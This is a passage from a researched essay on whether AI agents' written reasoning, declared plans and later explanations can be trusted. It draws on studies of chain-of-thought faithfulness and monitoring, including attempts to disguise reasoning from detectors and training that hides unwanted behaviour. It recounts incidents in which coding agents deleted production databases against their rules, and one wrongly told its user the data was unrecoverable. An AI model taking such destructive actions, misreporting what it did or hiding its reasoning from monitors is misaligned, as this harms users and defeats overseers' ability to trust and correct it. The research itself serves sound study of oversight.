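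In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested the same dependence on newer models. They took a model's correct solutions, corrupted one step in each, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Sometimes the model ignored the corrupted step, sometimes it noticed and corrected the error, and sometimes it followed the error to a wrong answer. Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the error in 3.9% of continuations on school arithmetic, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

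The planted errors in arithmetic were changed numbers, while the others were misleading sentences. To separate the effect of the kind of error from that of difficulty, Jia and Mu also planted numerical errors in hard arithmetic, and the model followed 64.5% of them. The difficulty of the task therefore mattered much more than the kind of error. A model trained specifically to reason followed planted errors less often. How often a model silently ignored an error is much less certain, because the measured share ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% depending on the instructions given to the LLM judge. The share of cases in which the model followed the error did not change with those instructions.

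### Reasoning after the answer is settled

A chain of thought can make a choice look open when the model has already made it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of guessing a model's final answer from part of its reasoning: training a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity; interrupting the model and forcing it to answer; and asking another language model whether the text so far had reached a conclusion.

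On MMLU, a broad test that relies heavily on recall, the probe and the forced answers identified the final choice long before the reader of the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. The difference fell less for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, from 0.435 to 0.227, so a gap remained for that model even on difficult questions.

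Changes of mind in the text were more trustworthy. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe registered a large shift in confidence. But the evidence was inconsistent on whether the written and internal shifts happened at the same moment.

If an agent writes several sentences weighing `staging` against `default`, that is weak evidence that it was undecided, because it may have settled on `default` before writing the first sentence. If it writes that it was wrong about `default` and must switch, that is stronger evidence that its confidence changed during the run.

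Readers also have trouble telling which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models 50 times from each step of the models' solutions to math problems and measured how often the final answer stayed the same. In one geometry problem, the model twice checked whether it had made an error. The first check changed nothing, but the second found a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

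LLM judges were better than a simple baseline at identifying the steps that mattered, but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed. After training for the task, they came close to that limit on solutions that ended in a wrong answer but still did poorly on correct ones. This is fairly good news for investigators, who mostly read records of failures, although the tests used small models on mathematics problems.

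Du and colleagues also found that when a small model got a problem wrong with its extended reasoning mode off, the most influential step was often the one that stated the answer. The earlier steps had not been leading to that answer. This resembles a slip, but it could also mean that the model had no settled answer and produced one because it had to.

### When the model needs the reasoning

Hint tests may understate how much a chain of thought shows, because the hints are so easy to use. A model doesn't need to reason in writing to copy a letter that a professor recommends. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives an architectural reason to expect harder tasks to be different. A language model processes text through a fixed stack of layers, and within one pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Results from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the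 model writes something down and then reads it, so a long enough series of dependent steps has to pass through the text.

The same paper states two limits to this argument. The argument shows that some of the reasoning must appear in the text, but other relevant reasoning may not. It also applies only to tasks too long for a single pass.

METR tested the idea by making the hints harder. It gave models clues to math problems that they had failed in all ten attempts. Some clues stated the answer, while others required a calculation or hid the answer in an email exchange. The answers were whole numbers rather than options from a list, so a model was unlikely to guess them. To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR asked the models to decode each clue immediately.

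METR also distinguished two standards of faithfulness. The strict one requires the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one requires only that it show every major step in working the clue out. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 * 2". A model might write that it dreamt of multiplying 8 by 2, later wonder what 16 plus 7 is, and answer 23. This misstates where the numbers came from but shows the calculation accurately, so it meets only the relaxed standard.

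Models often failed the strict standard, even with complex clues. But in 21,272 trajectories where the clue required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly met neither standard. A separate detector, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, caught 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the others. It still caught about 99% when the clues were trivial. Professional red-teamers spent 119 hours on prompts meant to disguise the reasoning but could not get the detector to miss a model's use of a clue.

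Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached similar conclusions in parallel in 2025, using different models. Du and colleagues summarise their finding by saying that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

METR's setting was artificial. An unusual prompt pushed the models to use the clues, and the cases with and without clues came from different sets of problems, which could have made detection easier. The researchers conclude that complex behaviour should usually show in the reasoning, but simple behaviour may not.

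*Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI, covers more kinds of behaviour. According to *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), a monitor in its tests tries to detect an outside influence on the answer, the steps needed to solve a task, or a property of the final response. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains are generally easier to monitor. But *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the tests to two related Google models and found them about equally monitorable, although one wrote much shorter chains.

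Another worry is that a model able to control its reasoning text could keep things out of it. *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared how well 12 models followed instructions to add to their reasoning, change its style or leave something out with how easy the models were to monitor. The relationship between the two varied across instructions and tests, so how well a model follows such instructions does not reliably indicate how easy it is to monitor.

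The argument from necessity only partly helps with the agent that had two database connections. If the agent had to trace a configuration through six files to work out where `default` led, it probably needed to write down the steps, and an investigator can check them for a false belief. But a current model could choose between `default` and `staging` without writing anything, so a written "I'll use `staging`" may not have guided the choice.

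### An omitted cue and a misreported plan

Hint tests mostly detect omissions. The model picks B partly because of the professor, then writes an argument for B that leaves the professor out. But it does intend to answer B, and the text shows that. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how the omission can happen when a hidden cue influences the many small choices in reasoning while each step still looks sensible. It concludes that such nudges can produce some harmful behaviour but cannot support complex scheming.

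A misreported plan is a different failure, in which something other than the stated plan guides what the model does. The two failures affect the purge log differently.

Suppose the agent chose `default` because an example in its prompt used that name, but wrote only that `default` was the test copy. Its explanation is incomplete, but it carried out the plan it reported, to delete on `default`. If it believed what it wrote, the error is still correctly classified as a mistake, though the team may fix the wrong thing by documenting the connection and leaving the misleading example in place.

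Now suppose the agent had decided to run the command on production because the staging password kept failing, but still wrote "I'll run this on `staging`". The command looks like a slip when compared with that text, although the agent did what it planned. If it knew the rule, it committed a violation. Only this second failure directly distorts the choice between slip and mistake.

Omissions from a chain of thought are a bigger problem for distinguishing mistakes from violations, because that distinction depends on what the agent knew. An agent that knew about a prohibition but left it out of its reasoning will look like one that didn't know about it.

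An acknowledgment rate of 25% or 39% measures how often models acknowledge one planted influence among many, so it doesn't estimate how often agents misstate their plans. That rate could be high or low regardless of how accurately a model reports what it is about to do.

*FaithCoT-Bench* comes closer to an investigator's problem because it evaluates chains individually. Two experts labelled more than 1,000 chains from four models as faithful or unfaithful. They judged 204 of the 393 chains that led to wrong answers unfaithful (52%), compared with 185 of the 790 that led to correct ones (23%). On these figures, an investigator who reads logs only after failures would be reading chains that are more often unfaithful.

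The gap probably overstates the danger. The experts could not see the models' internal reasoning either, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps and broken logic. Shen and colleagues count a chain as unfaithful when its steps don't really connect to the question or the answer. But a model that reasons badly and reports its reasoning accurately can produce such a chain, and bad reasoning also leads to wrong answers.

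### Summaries and training

Investigators may never see the raw chain of thought that these experiments study. Anthropic's recent Claude models and the closed models of OpenAI and Google give users a summary of it instead. If the summary doesn't mention a prohibition, the raw reasoning may or may not have mentioned it.

Because the raw reasoning of open-weight models is available, researchers can estimate how much a reader would miss without it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Words connected with the hint appeared only in the reasoning in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained such words, though 93% of its reasoning texts did. These figures are rough because they rely on keyword matching, and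 words such as "source" or "evaluation" can appear in long reasoning for other reasons. A summary of the reasoning might also keep details that a final answer would leave out.

Hint tests have also become harder to run on newer models. METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints more than 85% of the time unless a special prompt pushed it to use them, and Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, later described such tests as no longer informative, although newer Claude models still follow some hints. Researchers can only score responses in which the model uses the hint, so the published percentages mostly describe older or open-weight models.

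Training can change what the reasoning reveals. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that score well, and the reward may depend only on the final answer. Young, citing a study by Chen and colleagues, reports that models that learned to exploit hints through such training mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* gives a more hopeful account of rewards for verifiably correct answers, in which monitorability emerges without anyone training for it.

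Rewarding or punishing the reasoning text itself carries a more direct risk. METR notes research in which training against unwanted behaviour in the chain of thought hid the behaviour without ending it. Zaman and Srivastava warn that rewarding models for mentioning hints could teach them to mention hints instead of reporting what influenced their answers.

In the case of the purge command, a developer might penalise reasoning in which the agent justifies breaking a rule. The agent might then learn to respect the rule, or it might learn to write that `default` is a test copy and delete the production rows anyway. Someone reading the log would then classify a violation as a mistake.

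## Do agents carry out the decisions and plans they state?

When an agent writes "I'll run this on `staging`" and then deletes rows through `default`, the mismatch is evidence of a slip only if agents usually act on such statements. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether they do, and the results look contradictory. In a poker game, agents almost always took the action they had just announced. In household and coding tasks, most agents did not complete their plans in the order they had declared.

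An agent can go wrong between its reasoning and the decision it states, or between that decision and its action. For example, an agent might read a configuration file showing that `default` leads to production, conclude "so I'll use `default`", and use it. This error resembles a mistake because the agent carried out a decision that didn't follow from its reasoning. If the agent instead concludes "so I'll use `staging`" but writes `default`, the error resembles a slip because the decision was sound and the action departed from it.

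Researchers use the word "faithful" for both links. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, call an agent's reasoning unfaithful when its steps lack support, even if the reasoning determines what the agent does. In their example, an agent correctly answers "Animorphs" after assuming the answer in an intermediate step. That reasoning could still be faithful in the more common sense, because it may well have produced the answer.

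### From a decision to the next line

In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), language models played Texas Hold'em poker against copies of themselves. Some had to reason, write a decision on its own line (fold, check, call or raise), and then give the action in a format the game could read. The decision and the action differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

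Wang also tried a cruder method, closer to what a team might use on ordinary logs. A program searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" and treated the last match as the decision. By this measure, Haiku contradicted itself 26.4% of the time and Gemini 22.0%. Most of those contradictions were artefacts of the program, because players often mention several actions before choosing one, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger", and the program often picked up an action the player had rejected. A team that searched its logs this way would record a slip in about one decision in four, and most of those slips would be false.

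The low figures also cover only a narrow case, in which the agent writes its decision line just before acting and has little to do except repeat a word. They are weak evidence of whether an agent carries out a decision it stated twenty steps earlier. DeepSeek's figure is further limited to the 62% of its responses that contained a decision line.

Some models often contradict themselves within a single response. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which models made substantive tool calls. An LLM judge found that 8.57% of them combined a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. The rate was about 1% for GPT-4.1 and 50% for Llama-4-Scout. If the refusal expressed the model's decision, these calls were slips. But the refusal might also be a stock phrase that had no influence on the call, and the text alone doesn't show which it was. An investigator therefore needs to know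 how often a particular model's statements match its actions before treating a mismatch as a slip.

### A rule written out and set aside

Wang found more problems in the step from reasoning to decision. To study it, he used equity and pot odds as his standard for good play. A player's equity is its chance of winning the pot. The pot odds are the share of the final pot that the player must pay to stay in. If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10 / (50 + 10) = 0.167, so a call makes money on average if the equity is above 16.7%.

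In this part of the study, the agent wrote down its estimates of both numbers, a rule and its decision. The rule was to fold if the equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call. Wang compared each decision with a reference action calculated from 500 simulated outcomes. Haiku made 653 wrong decisions that Wang could analyse in full:

| Source of the error | Share of Haiku's errors |
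|---|---|
| Wrong input: the equity estimate was off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% |
| Misapplied rule: the decision did not follow from the agent's own numbers | 33.4% |
| Borderline: the numbers were close to a threshold | 28.8% |

Errors caused by wrong inputs are the easiest to label. An agent that folds a strong hand because it thinks the hand is weak has made a mistake rather than a slip. Borderline cases are hardly worth labelling, since a small change in the agent's estimate would have made the decision correct.

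Misapplied rules are harder to classify. In the example Wang gives, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Under the rule, it should have raised, because its equity was above the threshold of 0.217. Haiku instead decided to call, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength against multiple opponents", and then called.

Wang regards this as an invalid inference from correct premises, which would make it a rule-based mistake in Reason's scheme. Haiku did what it had decided, so this was not a slip between decision and action. Nor was it a lapse, since the rule was on the line above. But a mistake requires a plan that could not achieve the goal, and the goal here was to win chips. With a final pot of 60 chips and no further betting, the call would earn 0.42 × 60 − 10 = 15.2 chips on average.

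I think violation fits better, because Haiku had the rule in its context and gave a reason for doing something else. But that label assumes Haiku had accepted the rule. The prompt supplied the rule's exact wording and told Haiku to write it out, so finding it in the log doesn't show that Haiku had adopted it as its plan. Haiku also gave its reason after the decision, so the reason may not be what produced the decision. If Haiku never treated the rule as binding, the call may have been cautious play rather than an error.

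The pattern across hands supports this reading over a slip in comparing the numbers. Careless comparisons should produce errors in both directions, but 99.5% of Haiku's 218 misapplications were too cautious. When Wang then told the agent to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. By contrast, players that received a similar rule without having to write out their numbers matched the reference action in 54.6% of decisions, hardly more than the 53.1% for players with no rule. Being ordered to obey the rule thus made more difference than knowing it, as one would expect if the agent had been setting the rule aside.

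The mix of errors depends on the model. Misapplied rules made up 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's 466 errors, and wrong inputs made up 51.5%. A team using DeepSeek would gain more from giving it an equity calculator than from telling it to follow the rule. Some of the counted errors may have been good plays, because Wang's reference is a simple heuristic that does not capture optimal play.

Other studies report a "knowing-doing gap" without showing whether the model drew the wrong conclusion from what it knew or failed to carry out the right one. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), which compares a model's written calculations directly with its actions, the calculations identified the best option in 89% of cases, but the model often failed to act on them. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) uses models' internal states to trace most tool-use mismatches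 to the step between recognising the need for a tool and calling it.

Reasoning just before acting can narrow the gap between what a model judges to be right and what it does. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared two versions of a Qwen model on tasks that required outside tools. The version without extended reasoning judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than the reverse, by 42.58 percentage points. In the reasoning version, the difference was 1.96 points.

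### Swapping the reasoning

An agent's action can match its stated decision even if the statement didn't influence the action, because both could come from a choice the model had already made. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested this influence directly by giving agents reasoning written for a different situation.

In one experiment, an agent had to archive every unlocked log file and never touch a locked one. A background program occasionally locked or unlocked a file. It announced which file had changed but not its new state, so the agent had to work that out from the history. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning, and in about 2% when it reasoned first.

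For the swap, the researchers made pairs of histories that were identical except that one file was locked in one version and unlocked in the other. The model wrote its reasoning for each version. The researchers then gave the agent in the locked version the reasoning from the unlocked version and counted how often it moved the file.

| Situation | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
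| File locked, agent's own reasoning | 0 | 0 |
| File locked, reasoning from the unlocked version | 43 | 41 |
| File unlocked, agent's own reasoning | 45 | 41 |

With the swapped reasoning, the agents moved the locked file almost as often as they would have moved an unlocked one, although the history showed that it was locked. In these tests, the reasoning directed the agents' actions rather than just recording them. An error produced this way has the structure of a mistake, since the agent carries out a decision that rests on a false belief.

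The result was less general when the lock had changed since the start. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning and moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it had its own reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B did so in only 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 when it had its own. Both models are small and come from the same developer, and the swaps tested single decisions in a very simple file system.

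Changing only the sentences about the lock in the reasoning altered the move in just one pair. The action seems to have depended more on the conclusion about what to do than on any individual statement of fact. An investigator who finds "`default` is the test copy" in a log therefore can't assume that correcting that sentence would have stopped the deletion.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, with an agent that had to fetch a key and reach a goal in a small maze. When they combined the description of one position with reasoning written for another, the agent assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action it had originally taken from the described position.

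They also found that the agent's preferred move usually settled halfway through the reasoning. When the agent wrote down its choice, its preference had almost always settled already, typically about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. So the reasoning can shape a choice even when the sentence announcing the choice only records it. That sentence still helps classify errors, because it shows what the agent was about to do.

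In three examples, the maze agent walked into a wall even though the model, when researchers asked it in a separate run, correctly answered that the way was blocked. These errors look like slips, but an answer from a separate run doesn't show that the agent was taking the wall into account when it chose its move.

### Notes that go out of date

An agent can also act on something it wrote much earlier, which can make it less safe if the situation has since changed. Mouseli and Moayedi selected 75 cases for each model in which the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and then had the background program lock it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes were still in the prompt, and in 10 when the researchers had removed them.

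The file agent made a mistake because it acted as if an outdated note were still true. Repeating that note before every move would make things worse. The purging agent's error was a lapse, because it failed to act on a note that was still correct.

Fresh reasoning reduced unsafe moves only from 31 to 21. In all 21, the same file had changed state earlier in the history, and the agent wrongly concluded that it was unlocked. If the error was a false belief, clearer information should help, and numbering the announcements so that the agent could tell them apart reduced unsafe moves from 26 to 13 in a rerun.

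### How often whole plans survive

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied longer commitments. A model wrote a plan for a task, then worked on it in an ordinary agent loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one. The plan stayed in the prompt, but nothing forced the agent to follow it. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out, in the declared order, every step that the program could match to an action. Extra actions between the steps did not count against the agent.

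The tasks came from four benchmarks: household chores in a text simulation (ALFWorld), two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena), and real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). The detailed results give these percentages of runs in which the plan survived:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
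| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on software bugs. The text's range for WebArena, 65.6–69.1%, also doesn't match the detailed results. In both sets of figures, plans survived more often on WebArena than on the other benchmarks.

Longer plans survived less often. On ALFWorld, 36.5–49.6% of plans with four or five steps survived, compared with 4.8–21.4% of those with six or seven and almost none of those with eight or more. Longer plans may also come from harder tasks, so length is probably not the only cause.

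What counts as following a plan is not obvious. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71% of them. Their kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.35 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that they would have agreed on about 55% of the runs by chance. The program agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, so the survival rates are rough.

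### When departing from a plan is sensible

An agent can depart from its stated plan without making an error. In one of the household tasks, the agent planned to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, and then look for a second pillow. It found both on an armchair. After moving the first, it went back for the second without searching. Skipping the search was sensible because the agent had already found the second pillow.

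An agent that changes its plan after learning something new is carrying out its revised intention, so its action is not a slip even if it contradicts the original plan. Oota and colleagues' check could not distinguish such a change of plan from a slip. In their "sequential" planning mode, the agent may revise the remaining steps as it goes, but the check still compared its actions with the plan it first declared. DeepSeek chose this mode for most of the ALFWorld tasks.

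If agents' departures from their plans were mostly errors, forcing them to follow the plans should help. Oota and colleagues tested this with a program that carried out a plan without allowing changes. Gemma's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 15.3% to 51.5%, but DeepSeek's on WebArena fell from 47.2% to 37.2%. The paper's most striking improvement, from 48% to 92% for DeepSeek on ALFWorld, came from a method that tries several plans and picks the best attempt, so it is little evidence that sticking to one plan helps.

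Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs by coding agents and found both useful and harmful departures from the plan. The plan came from the developers' instructions, which were to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug, and check the fix. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs, whose descriptions probably already showed where the problem was, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones. Each model also fixed a few bugs only when it had no plan. With the plan, it wrote a faulty reproduction test and repeatedly tried to make it pass.

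Overall, though, all four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan. Repeating the plan every five steps improved their success and made DeepSeek-V3 follow the plan more closely. That suggests some of the skipped steps were lapses, since a reminder would have less effect on an agent that had good reason to skip a step. The evidence is not conclusive, because repeating an instruction can also make an agent give it more weight.

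An agent can also make an error by keeping to its plan. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested whether agents remember to do things later, such as taking medication at 9 p.m., during a simulated week of other activities. Some tasks were cancelled, changed or rescheduled, so an agent that stuck to its first intention would do the wrong thing. The best method scored 65.1% on a measure that penalises both missed tasks and actions at the wrong time. Methods that missed fewer tasks often did so by acting too readily. An agent that seems to have few lapses may therefore be carrying out intentions it should have dropped.

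To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to look at what happened between the plan and the departure from it. Suppose the purging agent planned to back up the table before deleting rows, but never did. If it found a backup from a minute earlier and noted that another was unnecessary, it adapted its plan. If it spent forty steps fixing a test and then deleted the rows without any sign of reconsidering, the missing backup looks like a lapse. A check on the order of the steps would give the same result for both runs.

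### Why one step and a whole plan look so different

Small error rates at each step add up over a long plan, but not enough to explain the difference between the poker results and the plan results. If an agent had a 0.7% chance of departing from each step, independently of the others, it would follow every step of a six-step plan in about 96% of runs (0.993⁶ ≈ 0.96). For that figure to fall to about 26%, the agent would have to depart from one step in five (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

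This comparison is rough because the models and tasks differed, and so did what each measurement required of the agent. The poker player states its decision after seeing its cards and acts before anything changes. The household agent writes its plan before it knows where the pillows are, and any later observation can give it a reason to do something else. The plan check also fails a run for a single missing step, even if the agent completed all the others or no longer needed that one.

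An agent's promise is even less closely tied to its actions than a plan is. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), agents from three model families expressed a strong commitment to their rules in every run, then broke them under pressure in 2.9–6.2% of runs. The agents that broke the rules had promised as firmly as the others, so their promises could not be used to predict which runs would include violations.

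These results support judging the `purge-expired` command against the last specific target the agent stated before running it. A team can ensure that the agent states a target by requiring it to name the database on a separate line immediately before each deletion. If the line names `staging` and the command names `default`, the team has good evidence of a slip, provided the model rarely contradicts such lines. If both name `default`, the error came earlier, in what the agent believed about the connection or in how much weight it gave to the rule.

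## Can an explanation given after the error be trusted?

If the purging agent never named its target before it ran the command, the engineer can still ask it afterwards what it meant to do. Research on human error relies largely on such accounts. Psychologists have tested the accuracy of these accounts, and people seem to be better at reporting what they meant to do than why they did it.

### People's reports of their reasons

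Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

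In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning a pair like "ocean–moon" made them more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

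Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice are often judging what would plausibly have caused it, as an outsider would, rather than remembering what did. In a further study that supports this, 86% of the students who read an extract from a novel describing a baby's messy crib reported that the description had added to the emotional impact. The description had no detectable effect, and students who read the extract without the description predicted almost exactly the effect that the others reported.

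Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the accuracy of a report depends on when and how the researcher asks for it. On their account, people can report what they are attending to, which short-term memory holds for a few seconds. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report the intermediate result 315 because they had to hold it in mind, but someone who adds 3 and 4 has nothing to report because the answer comes straight from memory. A person questioned later has to retrieve the steps from long-term memory and may infer any they can't retrieve.

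Reports made during a task match behaviour closely. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, the reasons people gave for placing a card fitted the placement in all but 2 of 1,962 cases. The poker-playing agents were similarly consistent when they stated a decision just before acting.

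Ericsson and Simon also objected to the questions in many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. A student can't remember why she behaved differently from students who learned other word pairs, because she never made that comparison. Ericsson and Simon preferred questions about a specific occasion. For example, interviewers asked pilots returning from combat to think of a time when they had felt acutely disoriented, and then to describe what they had seen, heard or felt.

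Slips are hard to explain afterward, even in response to good questions, because with practice people stop paying attention to the intermediate steps of a routine. A person who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster may be able to report that they wanted toast, but not why they reached for the wrong switch.

### What someone meant and why they did it

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know some things about themselves better than observers do, including their plans and whether they were pursuing a particular intention. Their evidence is mostly about the causes of behavior, but telling a slip from a mistake depends more on intentions and beliefs. Norman's collection of slips can therefore be useful even if his informants were wrong about why they slipped.

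But people can also lose track of what they chose. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the person the photograph they had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice.

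People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time (13%), and no more than 26% by the most generous count. They explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as choices they had made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn.

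The researchers call this effect choice blindness. It suggests that the result people see can, within seconds, replace their memory of what they wanted. The effect may be weaker for everyday slips, because little depended on the choice of photograph, whereas someone who wanted toast will notice that the bread is still cold. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, found that people also make the opposite error, confidently rejecting an outcome they had wanted when they had reached it through an incorrect movement.

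### A deletion and a written confession

The PocketOS deletion of April 2026 is a good test of how far an agent's later explanation can be trusted, because both the customer and the hosting company, Railway, gave accounts of it. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reproduces the command the agent ran and the answer it gave when he asked why. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's account, confirms how the agent got access to the production volume and deleted it.

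The agent's answer mixes statements that other evidence can confirm with statements about what it had been thinking:

| What the agent wrote | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody had asked it to delete anything | Crane describes the assignment as a routine task in staging, and Railway agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database |
| It had a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested | Crane confirms that the quoted rule matches the coding tool's documented instructions and his own project rules |
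| It had not read Railway's documentation on volumes | A full trajectory would show whether it opened the pages |
| It was trying to "fix" a credential mismatch | The mismatch came before the deletion, which fits this motive but does not establish it |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning written before the command could support this, but Crane's post contains none |

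The first three statements describe events or text, so they add little to a complete log. The statement about guessing matters most for classifying the error because it implies that the agent was mistaken about the volume. It is plausible, but an outsider would also conclude this about an agent that was working in staging and deleted production data.

The agent's admission that it broke its rules is ambiguous. The rule it quoted prohibits destructive "git" commands, which change a project's saved code history, but the command that deleted the volume was not a git command. In its answer, the agent argued that deleting a volume is far worse than the examples in the rule, which shows that it read the rule broadly after the deletion. If it had also read the rule broadly before, the deletion violated that rule, but if it had thought the rule covered only git, it was mistaken about what the rule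 required.

An earlier case shows that agents can be confidently wrong about the damage they have done. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, along with data on more than 1,200 executives, according to Fortune (2025). Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that the agent then told the user the data could not be restored, but the user tried anyway and restored the data.

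### What a later answer is computed from

A person remembers an event through traces it left in their brain, but an agent usually has no such separate memory of a run. When the engineer asks why it deleted the rows, the model receives the instructions, the earlier steps, the tool results and the new question as one long text, and generates an answer from that text.

When a model explains an error, it can use both the visible words and the internal activity it computes at every position as it processes the text. If the model and the text are unchanged, this activity is essentially the same as when the agent acted. So if the network was representing `staging` while it wrote `default`, a trace of this could be available when it answers.

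A new session of the same model that receives the identical transcript has the same access as the session that carried out the deletion, and is in as good a position to explain it. Some or all of that access is lost if the surrounding program has shortened the log, removed the earlier reasoning or switched to another model. An agent that explains its error from a summary has no more access than any other reader of the summary.

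Models may not use this access well. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which 6 and 9 make 15 and you carry the 1.

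ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks* attributes the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written text but developed its own way of doing it. Its explanation therefore resembles those of the stocking shoppers, who gave a plausible account of a process they could not observe. Although the model misdescribed how it had calculated the sum, it was still right about what it was trying to calculate.

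In a later Anthropic study, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey forced models to answer with an out-of-place word, such as "bread" in response to a sentence about a crooked painting, then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually described the word as an accident. But if he had inserted the internal pattern for "bread" into the network's activity before the forced word, they were more likely to accept it as intended.

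The visible text was the same in both cases, so the answers must have depended partly on the model's internal state from before the word appeared. An investigator would need this kind of access to the earlier state to identify a slip, but it is unreliable. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, detected and named an inserted concept only about 20% of the time. The forced word is also an easier case than a real slip. When an agent writes `default` out of habit, its own network produces the word, so the internal activity may favour `default` as well as `staging`.

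### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train models to report their failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, a "confession", after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate reward depends only on the confession's honesty. Admitting a failure cannot lower the reward for the main answer, so the model has no incentive to hide the failure.

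In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases. The share of failures it left unconfessed depends on how often it broke its instructions. If it did so in 40% of cases, it left 4.4 / 40 = 11% of its failures unconfessed, and if it did so in only 10%, it left 44% unconfessed.

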